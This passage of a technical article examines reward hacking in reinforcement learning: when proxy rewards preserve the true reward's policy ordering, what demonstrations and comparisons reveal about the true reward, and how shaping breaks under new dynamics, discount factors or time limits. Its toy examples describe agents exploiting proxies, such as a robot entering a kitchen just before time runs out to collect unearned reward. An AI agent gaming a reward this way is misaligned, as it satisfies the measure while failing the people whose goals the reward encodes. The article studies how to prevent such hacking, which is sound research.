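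This is why some research that defines equivalence by optimal policies ends up with rewards that share the whole ordering. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) looks for rewards that have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Its equivalence class allows potential-based shaping and positive scaling, which also preserve the whole ordering. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adopts the same definition, although it aims to measure how far the optimal policies of two rewards agree.

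### The case for preserving the whole ordering

A proxy should share more than the true reward's optimum, mainly because training may not reach that optimum. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason for their strict definition of hackability, noting that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and that better optimisation can suddenly produce very different behaviour. In Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running task, researchers found a cartwheeling policy that outperformed earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator. A developer who had seen only the earlier policies would have had little reason to expect cartwheels. An unhackable proxy would protect against harm from such a jump.

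In their study of reward learning, Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest that preserving the entire policy ordering may be prudent when the learning algorithm might not find the global optimum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that two rewards with the same optimal policies can lead to different distributions of learned policies.

An invented example shows how much can go wrong below the optimum. On each trip, a delivery robot chooses one of three routes:

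| Route | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle path | 10 | 10 |
| Road | 9 | 0 |
| Railway line | −100 | 9 |

Both rewards make the cycle path the best route. But a robot that never tries the cycle path during training will learn to use the railway line. A robot that has found the cycle path may still do badly if it sometimes picks another route. Taking the cycle path on 90 percent of trips and the railway line on the rest gives an average proxy reward of 9.9, almost the maximum, but an average true reward of −1. Always taking the road gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 9.

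### The case for preserving only the best policies

If a developer uses a reward only to compute an optimal policy, any optimality-equivalent reward will work, as Skalse and colleagues point out. This use is realistic in small environments, where a planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the value of every action exactly and keep improving the policy until no better one exists. In the two-state world, such a planner would always reach π₁₀ under the proxy (4, −1), even though the proxy reverses the order of π₀₀ and π₀₁.

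Requiring only a shared optimal policy also gives the designer more freedom to make learning easier. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) observes that infinitely many rewards may share the same optimal policies and that some of them make learning more efficient. Potential-based shaping already offers some of this freedom, but preserving the whole ordering of policies also means preserving how bad each mistake is relative to the others.

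A second argument is that designers can always specify the behaviour they want as an optimum, but may not be able to specify how they would rank all the alternatives, and may not even have a view about most of them. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 0 for the actions the policy might take and −1 for all others. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward. But rewards can't produce every ordering of policies, as the two-state world showed and as Skalse and colleagues also note, citing work by Abel and colleagues.

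These arguments support the weaker requirement when the agent actually finds an optimal policy. For an agent that only comes close, the shortfalls tell us how much protection a shared optimum gives. A policy's loss, meaning how far its value is below the best possible, is the sum of its visit counts times the shortfalls of the actions it takes. Suppose that no mistake's true shortfall is more than k times its proxy shortfall. Then, for every policy,

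true loss ≤ k · proxy loss

In the two-state world with the proxy (4, −1), the ratio is 3/2.33 = 1.29 for staying in state 0 and 2/0.67 = 3 for staying in state 1, so k is 3. A policy within 0.1 of the best possible proxy value is therefore within 0.3 of the best possible true value. For the delivery robot, taking the railway line loses 110 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy, so k is 110. To keep its average true loss per trip below 1, the robot would need an average proxy loss below about 0.009.

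A proxy with a shared optimum is therefore safe close to that optimum, but how close the agent has to get depends on k. If the proxy has a different optimum, no such bound exists, because an agent can reduce its proxy loss to 0 and still have a large true loss. The bound also allows the proxy to reverse the order of policies with almost no loss, which does the designer little harm.

However, both k and whether the optima agree depend on the true reward. A designer can estimate k only by knowing roughly how bad the worst mistakes are. In the delivery example, it would be enough to know that using the railway line is far worse than using the road. A proxy that deducted 100 for using the railway line would reduce k to 1, even if it still gave the road a reward of 0. It would still be hackable, because a robot that mixed the cycle path and the railway line could score higher under the proxy than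 one that always used the road, while doing worse under the true reward.

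## Can data show which equivalence class the true reward belongs to?

Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on the true reward, which a designer often can't write down. The designer can instead try to learn it from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a demonstrator and looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In other methods, people compare pairs of behaviours, and the program looks for a reward that agrees with their choices. The learned reward then serves as the proxy.

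Even unlimited data are usually consistent with many rewards, a problem called partial identifiability. The designer need not worry about this if all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent to the true one.

### Groups of rewards that fit the same data

In their study of reward learning, Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data. If the true reward is R, a learner with unlimited data observes f(R), which might be a table of how often a demonstrator takes each action in each state. The learner can't distinguish R from any other reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R). Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and these groups make up the invariance partition of f. The learner may return any reward in the true reward's group.

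What the designer wants to do with the learned reward also sorts rewards into groups. Let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. If g gives the same result for two rewards, the designer doesn't need to tell them apart. The data are sufficient when every group of f lies inside a group of g:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In that case the first partition refines the second.

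To apply this to hacking, let g(R) be the ordering of policies under R, so that the groups of g are the equivalence classes. If the data source's partition refines this one, the learned reward is trivially unhackable in the limit of unlimited data. Otherwise, some group in the data source's partition contains two rewards that order the policies differently, and if one is the true reward, the learner may return the other. By the impossibility theorem, that pair is hackable unless one of the two rewards is trivial.

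### Demonstrations of optimal behaviour

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a demonstrator always acts optimally and takes every optimal action at least some of the time, the demonstrations determine the reward only up to the optimality-preserving transformations of the previous section. In the two-state world with the true reward (4, 1), the demonstrator moves at every step. Every reward in the 143-degree arc is equally consistent with this behavior, including the hackable proxy (4, −1). More demonstrations would not narrow the arc, because they would show the same behavior.

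Skalse and Abate proved that optimal demonstrations reveal the policy ordering for every reward only if the environment has one state and two actions. In that case, one policy is better than another exactly when it takes the better action more often. In larger environments, they reveal it only for some rewards. For example, if the demonstrator shows that every action is optimal in every state, all policies must be equally good.

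We learn even less from optimal demonstrations if the demonstrator may leave out some optimal actions. The reward that is 0 everywhere then fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Recordings also cover only the states the demonstrator visits. If a robot starts in the hall and avoids the kitchen, the recordings won't show what it would do there. The learned reward can then take almost any values in the kitchen, as long as they don't make entering it attractive.

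### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, provided that we know how the cost of a mistake affects its frequency. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−β · shortfall(s, a))

The shortfall measures how bad the mistake is, as in the previous section, and the positive number β controls how strongly the demonstrator avoids worse mistakes.

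Under the reward (4, 1), staying has a shortfall of 3 in state 0 and 2 in state 1. With β = 1, the demonstrator stays with probability 0.047 in state 0 and 0.119 in state 1. The odds of staying rather than moving are e⁻³ and e⁻², so we can recover the shortfalls from their logarithms. Under (4, −1), the probabilities would be 0.088 and 0.339, so we could tell the two rewards apart with enough data.

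These demonstrations are enough to identify the equivalence class, because the shortfalls determine it. Skalse and colleagues proved that the demonstrations determine the reward up to potential-based shaping and successor redistribution. If we know β, they also determine the reward's scale, because scaling up the reward makes mistakes rarer.

The other common model is maximum causal entropy. Here the demonstrator maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is α times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s, including later bonuses, and let V(s) be the expected total from state s, including the bonus for the current step. The demonstrator's action probabilities are

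π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Since Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], we can solve for the reward:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The last two terms form a shaping term with potential −V, so the true reward is equivalent to α log π(a | s), which we can calculate from the demonstrator's behaviour alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a log-policy reward like this to represent all the rewards that would produce a given policy.

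For the reward (4, 1) with α = 1, the demonstrator stays in state 0 with probability 0.046 and in state 1 with probability 0.122. The logarithms of the four action probabilities are −3.075 for staying in state 0, −0.047 for leaving it, −2.103 for staying in state 1 and −0.130 for leaving it. Using these as rewards in the formulas for x and y recovers (4, 1), up to rounding. A designer who knows that the demonstrator fits this model can therefore get a trivially unhackable proxy by counting actions and taking the logarithms of their frequencies in each state.

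Economists call the same model dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour reveals only the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Researchers add a normalisation to single out one reward, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A designer who only wants to prevent hacking in the demonstrator's own environment needs neither normalisation, because all the rewards in the group rank the policies the same way.

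The ambiguity also arises outside finite environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of states and actions, where the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and changes that have zero probability of affecting the demonstrator's path.

### Comparisons between behaviours

People can also compare trajectories, which are complete runs of the agent, or fragments, which are finite pieces of runs. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, a person chooses between two trajectories with discounted total rewards G₁ and G₂, and prefers the second with probability

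exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

We can therefore infer how much better one trajectory is than another from how often people prefer it. With fragments, we can also compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. If people choose the transition with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p))/β. For example, with β = 1 and p = 0.73, the reward is about 1. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of all fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. This requires people to give meaningful answers when one option is an empty fragment.

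Comparisons between complete trajectories narrow down the reward slightly less. Shaping lowers a trajectory's total reward by the potential of its starting state, so it changes comparisons only between trajectories whose starting states have different potentials. The learned reward still belongs to the right equivalence class.

Comparisons without noise can narrow down the true reward much less. Suppose a robot chooses once between a safe action, which leads to an outcome worth 6, and a risky action, which is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0. A person who never makes a mistake will rank the three outcomes correctly, but would rank them the same way if the safe outcome were worth 4. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so the safe action is better if its outcome is worth 6 and worse if its outcome is worth 4. The comparisons fit both rewards, so the learned proxy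 may assign the wrong action a higher average reward.

The choices of a person who sometimes makes mistakes would reveal the difference. With β = 0.1, they would choose the best outcome over the middle one 60 percent of the time if the middle one is worth 6, and 65 percent of the time if it is worth 4. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison. With many other kinds of noise, the choices wouldn't reveal how far apart two totals are.

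A careful person can also supply the missing information by comparing lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. In the example, we could ask whether they prefer the middle outcome for certain or a coin toss between the other two. Skalse and colleagues used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on preferences between lotteries to prove that noiseless comparisons of all lotteries are enough to determine the equivalence class.

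The table lists what each source can't determine about the true reward, even with unlimited data. Comparisons of complete trajectories and lotteries also can't determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach, but those rewards don't affect the ordering.

| Data source | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect | Always inside the ordering class? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing all optimal actions | Optimality-preserving transformations | No, except with one state and two actions |
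| Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and successor redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum-causal-entropy policy | Shaping and successor redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Depends on the environment |
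| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least positive scaling and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; the full list is unknown | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | Positive scaling and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |

These results also assume that the data cover every relevant behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the options that people compared. If nobody judges a delivery route along the railway line, comparisons between the cycle path and the road won't show how bad the railway route is, however many there are.

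Combining data sources can help. In the example with safe and risky actions, one demonstration by someone acting optimally would settle the ordering, because choosing the safe action shows that the middle outcome is worth more than 5. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources together are strictly more informative than either alone whenever neither partition refines the other. However, they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward within a single environment, so they suggested collecting data from several environments.

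### Several environments and discount factors

Demonstrations that fit the Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy model identify the true reward's equivalence class for the environment they come from. Researchers still try to narrow down the reward further, partly because they want to use it in other environments, where rewards from the same class may no longer be equivalent.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that demonstrations from maximum-entropy agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the demonstrations are given under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

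The two-state world shows how this works. Suppose one demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9. A change to the reward escapes detection only if it is a shaping term for both, with some potential Φ for the first and some potential Ψ for the second. Staying in a state s then gives

−0.5Φ(s) = −0.1Ψ(s), and so Ψ(s) = 5Φ(s)

Moving from state 0 to state 1 gives

0.5Φ(1) − Φ(0) = 0.9Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) = 4.5Φ(1) − 5Φ(0)

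This holds only if Φ(0) = Φ(1), which means the change adds the same number to every reward. No demonstrator can reveal such a constant, because it doesn't affect behaviour.

A difference in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose one demonstrator lives in the flat where the kitchen door works, and another lives in a flat where the door sticks and crossing from the hall succeeds only 80 percent of the time. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so comparing the rewards for staying shows that both demonstrators must have the same potential function Φ. For an attempt to cross, shaping adds 0.9Φ(kitchen) − Φ(hall) in the first flat and 0.72Φ(kitchen) − 0.82Φ(hall) in the second. These agree only if the hall and the kitchen have the same potential, so the two demonstrators together reveal the reward up to a constant.

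The argument about the door requires a reward that depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues assume this. If the reward can also depend on the next state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to it leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. Changing the dynamics then cannot reveal this term, although changing the discount factor still can.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three experts are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Counting equations gives a rough idea of what such conditions involve. With two experts, there are 2|S| unknown potentials, and requiring both shaping terms to agree gives |S||A| equations. To leave only the constant undetermined, 2|S| − 1 of these equations must be independent. This is possible with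 as few as two actions per state, but not if the environments are too alike.

A learner that can choose the environments may need only a few. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that if the learner can set any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. The robot with a safe and a risky action shows why so few can be enough. By changing the probability that the risky action succeeds, we can test whether the middle outcome is worth more than 5, then, if so, whether it is worth more than 7.5, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it from 10 to about 0.01. Amin and Singh also found that when the learner can only choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to optimal.

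A designer can also restrict which rewards the learner considers, instead of collecting more data. Cao and colleagues give conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on the action, generalising results by Kim and colleagues (2021) and by Fu and colleagues (2018). In the kitchen example, suppose each step is worth a in the hall and b in the kitchen. Our earlier formulas then give x = 9(b − a) and y = −x. Apart from the trivial rewards, only two equivalence classes remain, one for each sign of b − a. Even an optimal demonstrator would now reveal the class, because going to the kitchen and staying there shows that b is larger than a. But if the household also minds the noise of the door, the true reward doesn't have this form, and the learned reward will be hackable.

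Some researchers try to recover less than the full ordering of policies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that approximately preserve a player's best responses in a game, without requiring the exact reward. This is similar to preserving only the optimal policies, so a learned reward that meets this standard may still be hackable.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

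So far we have assumed that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator, but Skalse and Abate also study learners whose model is wrong. If the learner assumes the model f but the demonstrator follows g, the learner returns a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward. Skalse and Abate ask when R′ is guaranteed to be equivalent to R.

For the Boltzmann-rational model, the guarantee still holds if the learner assumes the wrong value of β, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 in the two-state world, but the demonstrator has β = 2. The demonstrator makes fewer mistakes than one with β = 1 would, so the learner infers shortfalls of 6 and 4 instead of 3 and 2. The learned reward is (8, 2), which is twice the true reward and therefore equivalent to it.

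Now suppose the demonstrator pays more attention in state 0, with β = 2 there and β = 1 in state 1. The learner infers shortfalls of 6 and 2, which correspond to the reward (10, −2). The learned reward ranks π₀₀ below π₀₁, while the true reward ranks π₀₀ above π₀₁, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. But always moving is still the best policy under both. Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often, as this demonstrator does.

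Similarly, under the maximum-entropy model, the learned reward is guaranteed to give the correct ordering only if the learner's sole error is the value of α. Confusing the two standard models breaks this guarantee. If the learner assumes maximum entropy with α = 1, but the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the learned reward is about (3.92, 1.08) instead of (4, 1). This reward is hackable even though its direction is only a little over 1 degree from that of the true reward.

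If a learner assumes that demonstrations are optimal, that assumption must hold exactly, even if the designer only wants the learner to find the right optimal policies. The learner is guaranteed to find them for every true reward only if the demonstrator shows exactly the optimal actions.

Errors about the discount factor can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate proved that, unless actions have no influence on the next state, a model that can't detect shaping isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, however small. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.5, but the learner assumes 0.51. The learner then treats rewards that differ by a term of the form 0.51Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as equivalent. If Φ is 1,000 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, this term equals a valid shaping term for 0.5 plus an extra reward of 10 for every step that ends in state 1. If the designer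 adds it to the true reward and trains an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent's best policy is to go to state 1 and stay there, while the true reward favours always moving.

A learner that sets the rewards for staying to 0 would avoid this and infer approximately (4.04, 0.96), which is close to the true reward but still hackable. The size of the error therefore depends on which of the rewards that fit the data the learner picks. This choice made no difference when the discount factor was right.

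The same problem arises when the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities, because it may use successor redistribution that cancels only in its own model. If it estimates that the kitchen door sticks 20 percent of the time, it can add a million to the reward for getting through and deduct four million for getting stuck, because these average to zero under that estimate. If the door never sticks, every crossing earns an extra million.

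Human demonstrators are unlikely to fit any of these models exactly. All three models use a fixed discount factor, but Skalse and Abate point to a large behavioural literature which suggests that people discount hyperbolically, devaluing rewards steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. People also tend to avoid risk. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward, and better models reduced them. Better models can therefore help designers who want a roughly correct reward, but the guarantee of equivalence requires the model to be exactly right apart from β or α.

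### An unknown demonstrator

A designer who doesn't trust any particular model of how the demonstrator chooses actions might try to learn that model along with the reward, but then a reward and its negative can fit the same behaviour equally well. If a demonstrator moves at every step in the two-state world, they may be trying to maximise the reward (4, 1) or to minimise the reward (−4, −1). Each is the worst possible proxy for the other. The zero reward also fits if the demonstrator moves out of habit.

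According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot rule out all degenerate solutions by preferring explanations that are simple overall. Skalse and Abate also cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the demonstrator's model and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

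The designer can rule out the negative reward by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to do well, but this doesn't identify the equivalence class. Suppose we know that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, but β may be different and unknown in each state. The behaviour then reveals only the product of β and the shortfall in each state. In the two-state world these products are 3 and 2, which fit any two positive shortfalls if we choose β to match. Every reward in the 143-degree arc is possible again, so we learn no more about the policy ordering from the demonstrator's mistakes than we would from optimal demonstrations.

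## Does an equivalent proxy stay equivalent when the environment changes?

A proxy that is equivalent to the true reward in one environment may not be equivalent in another. A developer might move a robot trained in a simulator to a real flat, make it plan further ahead, or add a time limit. Such a change can alter how the true reward orders the policies. The proxy stays equivalent if its ordering changes in the same way, which depends on how it differs from the true reward.

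### New transition probabilities

The two-state world, with its discount factor of 0.5, had a trivial reward with r₀₀ = 0, r₀₁ = 1, r₁₀ = −2 and r₁₁ = −1. Every policy had value −1. Now suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 0. An agent that always goes to state 0 now takes action 1 at every step. If it starts in state 0, it receives 1 at every step, which adds up to 2. If it starts in state 1, it first receives −1 and then the same 2, discounted to 1, for a total of 0. The average is 1. The other values work out in the same way:

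| Policy | Value before the swap | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to state 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always stay | −1 | −1 |
| Always move | −1 | −1 |
| Always go to state 1 | −1 | −3 |

The reward is no longer trivial, so adding it to another reward can change the ordering of policies. Let the true reward be (4, 1), which rewards moves between states regardless of the action that causes them, and let the proxy be the true reward plus three times the previously trivial reward. The two are equivalent before the swap, but afterward the best policy under the proxy is to go to state 0 and stay there. That policy has a true value of 0.5, while always moving has a true value of 5.

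The problem comes from writing the shaping term as a function of the state and action. The four numbers come from a potential Φ that is 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1. If the designer instead enters 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each transition, going from state 1 to state 0 earns −2 whichever action the agent took. Every policy then has value −1 both before and after the swap. In the original world, the action determines the next state, so the two versions give the same rewards and nobody could tell them apart by running the agent there.

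Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the state-and-action version of shaping to show that a shaped reward can leave its equivalence class when the dynamics change. Shaping on transitions, by contrast, preserves the ordering under any transition probabilities and any starting distribution, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. The proof only adds up potentials along a run, so it doesn't depend on the probabilities. Successor redistribution has no version that stays equivalent under all dynamics, because it has to preserve an average that depends on the transition probabilities.

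If a designer's software accepts only rewards for states and actions, only constant rewards are trivial under all dynamics. If two actions in the same state had different rewards, we could make both lead to the same next state, and the agent would prefer the action with the higher reward. If two states had different rewards, we could let the agent choose which one to stay in, and it would prefer the one with the higher reward.

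### A new discount factor

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward when it enters a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later. Discounting reduces the later amount to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. If the discount factor changes, they no longer cancel.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can go straight to a destination or pass through another state on the way. A designer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 might add 900 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later 1,000 is discounted to 900, so the two changes cancel. With 0.95, it is discounted to only 950, so the detour is worth 50 less than before.

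To find the leftover in general, take a shaping term made for a discount factor γ₁ and use it with γ₂:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is a valid shaping term for γ₂. The rest adds a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) to every step that ends in s′.

In the two-state world with its original dynamics, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 turns the trivial reward into a penalty of 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 for every step that ends in state 1. An agent that always goes to state 1 gets a discounted total penalty of 8. The bracket adds −1 to the value of every policy, so this policy has a value of −9. Always going to state 0 has a value of −1, and always staying and always moving each have a value of −5.

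A small change in the discount factor matters more when the factor is close to 1, because the leftover shaping reward accumulates for longer. If a state's potential is 100 and the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the leftover reduces the reward by 0.9 on each step that ends in that state. An agent that stays there forever loses a discounted total of 900. The designer can avoid this by recalculating the shaping term with the new discount factor. Constant shifts need no correction, because a constant potential leaves the same amount at every step. Successor redistribution is also safe, because it preserves the average reward for each state and action, which doesn't depend on the discount factor.

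### How episodes end

As in the earlier maze example, the potential has to be 0 where an episode ends. Otherwise, an agent that stops in state sₙ after n steps keeps the shaping reward it received for entering that state, worth γⁿΦ(sₙ) after discounting, because no later step subtracts it. A time limit makes this leftover harder to avoid because it can end an episode in any state.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen example works for only three steps and can keep track of time. The proxy is the advance payment, which gives 9 for entering the kitchen and deducts 9 for leaving it:

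| Behaviour | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at the first step, leave at the last | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Wait in the hall, enter at the last step | 0 | 7.29 |

The advance payment was equivalent to the true reward when the robot worked forever. With a time limit, it favours a robot that enters the kitchen just before time runs out and collects the payment for dishwashing it won't have time to do. To fix this, the designer has to set the potential to 0 when time runs out. The robot then loses 10 on the last step if it starts that step in the kitchen, and earns nothing for entering the kitchen on that step. The reward must therefore depend on the time as well as the room.

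The leftover is harmless if it is the same for every policy, for example when all episodes have the same length and final state. Otherwise it changes what the agent gains by stopping. If all the possible final states have the same positive potential, the agent gains by finishing early, and if they have the same negative potential, it gains by prolonging the episode.

### Rewards learned in one environment and used in another

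When a program learns the proxy from demonstrations, the designer can't choose how the proxy differs from the true reward. None of the three standard kinds of demonstrator reveals successor redistribution, so the learned reward may contain any amount of it. Skalse and colleagues proved that this leaves the reward almost unconstrained in a new environment. For any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any choice of expected reward for each state and action, some redistribution that is undetectable under the old probabilities produces the chosen expected rewards under the new ones, wherever the probabilities differ.

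For each state and action, the proof solves two equations for the rewards of the possible next states. The equations fix the average reward under the old probabilities and under the new ones. Because each list of probabilities adds up to 1, two different lists can't be multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

The sticking door in the previous section is an example of this, and it also shows why equivalence can fail even when the environments differ only slightly. Suppose the door lets the robot through on 80 percent of attempts where the program learns the reward, and on 90 percent in the new flat where the robot will work. Adding 2,000 for getting through and deducting 8,000 for getting stuck changes the average reward per attempt by zero at 80 percent, but raises it by 1,000 at 90 percent. Reversing the signs lowers it by 1,000 in the new flat. One learned reward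 would therefore make the robot cross from the hall as often as possible, and the other would make it never try. At 81 percent, the entries would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, but the demonstrations don't rule that out.

Skalse and Abate measure the possible error with a distance that runs from 0, when two rewards order all policies the same way, to 1, when they order them in opposite ways. If the transition probabilities differ for even one action in one state, then for every true reward, the rewards that fit the data include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, and the two rewards in a pair may have different optimal policies. The same holds if only the discount factor changes, provided that actions can influence the next state. The first result applies to every model of the demonstrator whose predictions don't change under redistribution,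 and the second to every model whose predictions don't change under shaping. All three standard models meet both conditions.

The same distance measures the damage when the learner is wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or transition probabilities, as in the previous section. Skalse and Abate proved that no bound below 0.5 can hold for the distance between the true and learned rewards, however small the learner's error is. If the learner might return either of two rewards that are almost 1 apart, they can't both be much closer than 0.5 to the true reward. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly perpendicular, but by their formula the angle is 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still large, since it is also the distance between any non-trivial reward and a trivial one. The result matters in practice because estimates of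 how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

One published example puts a robot on a grid whose edges wrap around. In the slippery version, a robot that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. We can add numbers to this example. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every move with a rightward part and −1 for every move with a leftward part. A second reward gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards. If the grid stops being slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so the two rewards now rank all policies in opposite orders.

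These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the data, and a learner that favours small or simple rewards may never return it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards a learner considers could avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories can also help, because they determine the reward except for shaping and the rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach. A reward learned from these comparisons therefore stays equivalent under new dynamics if the discount factor stays the same, no new transitions become reachable, and the assumed form of the noise is right.

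### Learning a reward that survives new dynamics

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to separate what the demonstrator wants from the environment in which they act. It trains a policy alongside a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives more reward the more its behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. In the simplest version, the classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

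exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action and f is a function that the classifier learns. At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability.

The reward from the previous section, which was equivalent to the true reward for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, can fail completely under new dynamics. In the two-state world with the true reward (4, 1), its entries are −0.047 for action 1 in state 0 and −0.130 for action 0 in state 1, while the other two are below −2. If the actions swap effects, this reward still favors the demonstrator's usual actions, but they now keep the agent where it is. Never moving is the worst policy under the true reward.

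To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" keeps the learned reward g after training and discards the shaping potential h. It proves that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward up to a constant. The kitchen example, where the robot can go to either room from each room, shows why. Suppose two rewards depend only on the current room and differ by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Their difference can't depend on the next room, so Φ must be the same in both rooms, and the rewards differ only by a constant.

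In general, the environment has to allow this kind of separation between current and next states. Fu and colleagues call this property decomposability and note that it holds, for example, if the agent can get from every state to every other and can stay in any state. A state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in one such environment then gives the right optimal policy under all dynamics.

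They also state a converse, that any reward with the right optimal policies under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is false for rewards that can depend on the next state, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward also preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. If the true reward depends only on the state, the converse holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

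Fu and colleagues trained a demonstrator on a known reward, hid that reward from the learner, and then used the learned reward in an environment with significantly different dynamics. They report that state-only rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour there, while methods that ignored shaping failed. The tests suited the method, which needs a true reward that depends only on the state. If a household minds the noise of the kitchen door, for example, its true reward depends on more than the state, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

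Jenner and Gleave found that the adversarial method can learn a reward with errors that shaping can't explain, which is a reason for caution about what it learns in practice. They wrote a program that searches for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible. On a 10 × 10 grid with a reward for reaching one corner, the program recovered something close to this reward even after they had disguised it with random shaping. But when they applied the program to a reward that the adversarial method had learned on the same kind of grid, no potential brought that reward close to the true one. However, their reward model had a separate entry for every transition, so the guarantee for state-only rewards didn't cover it.

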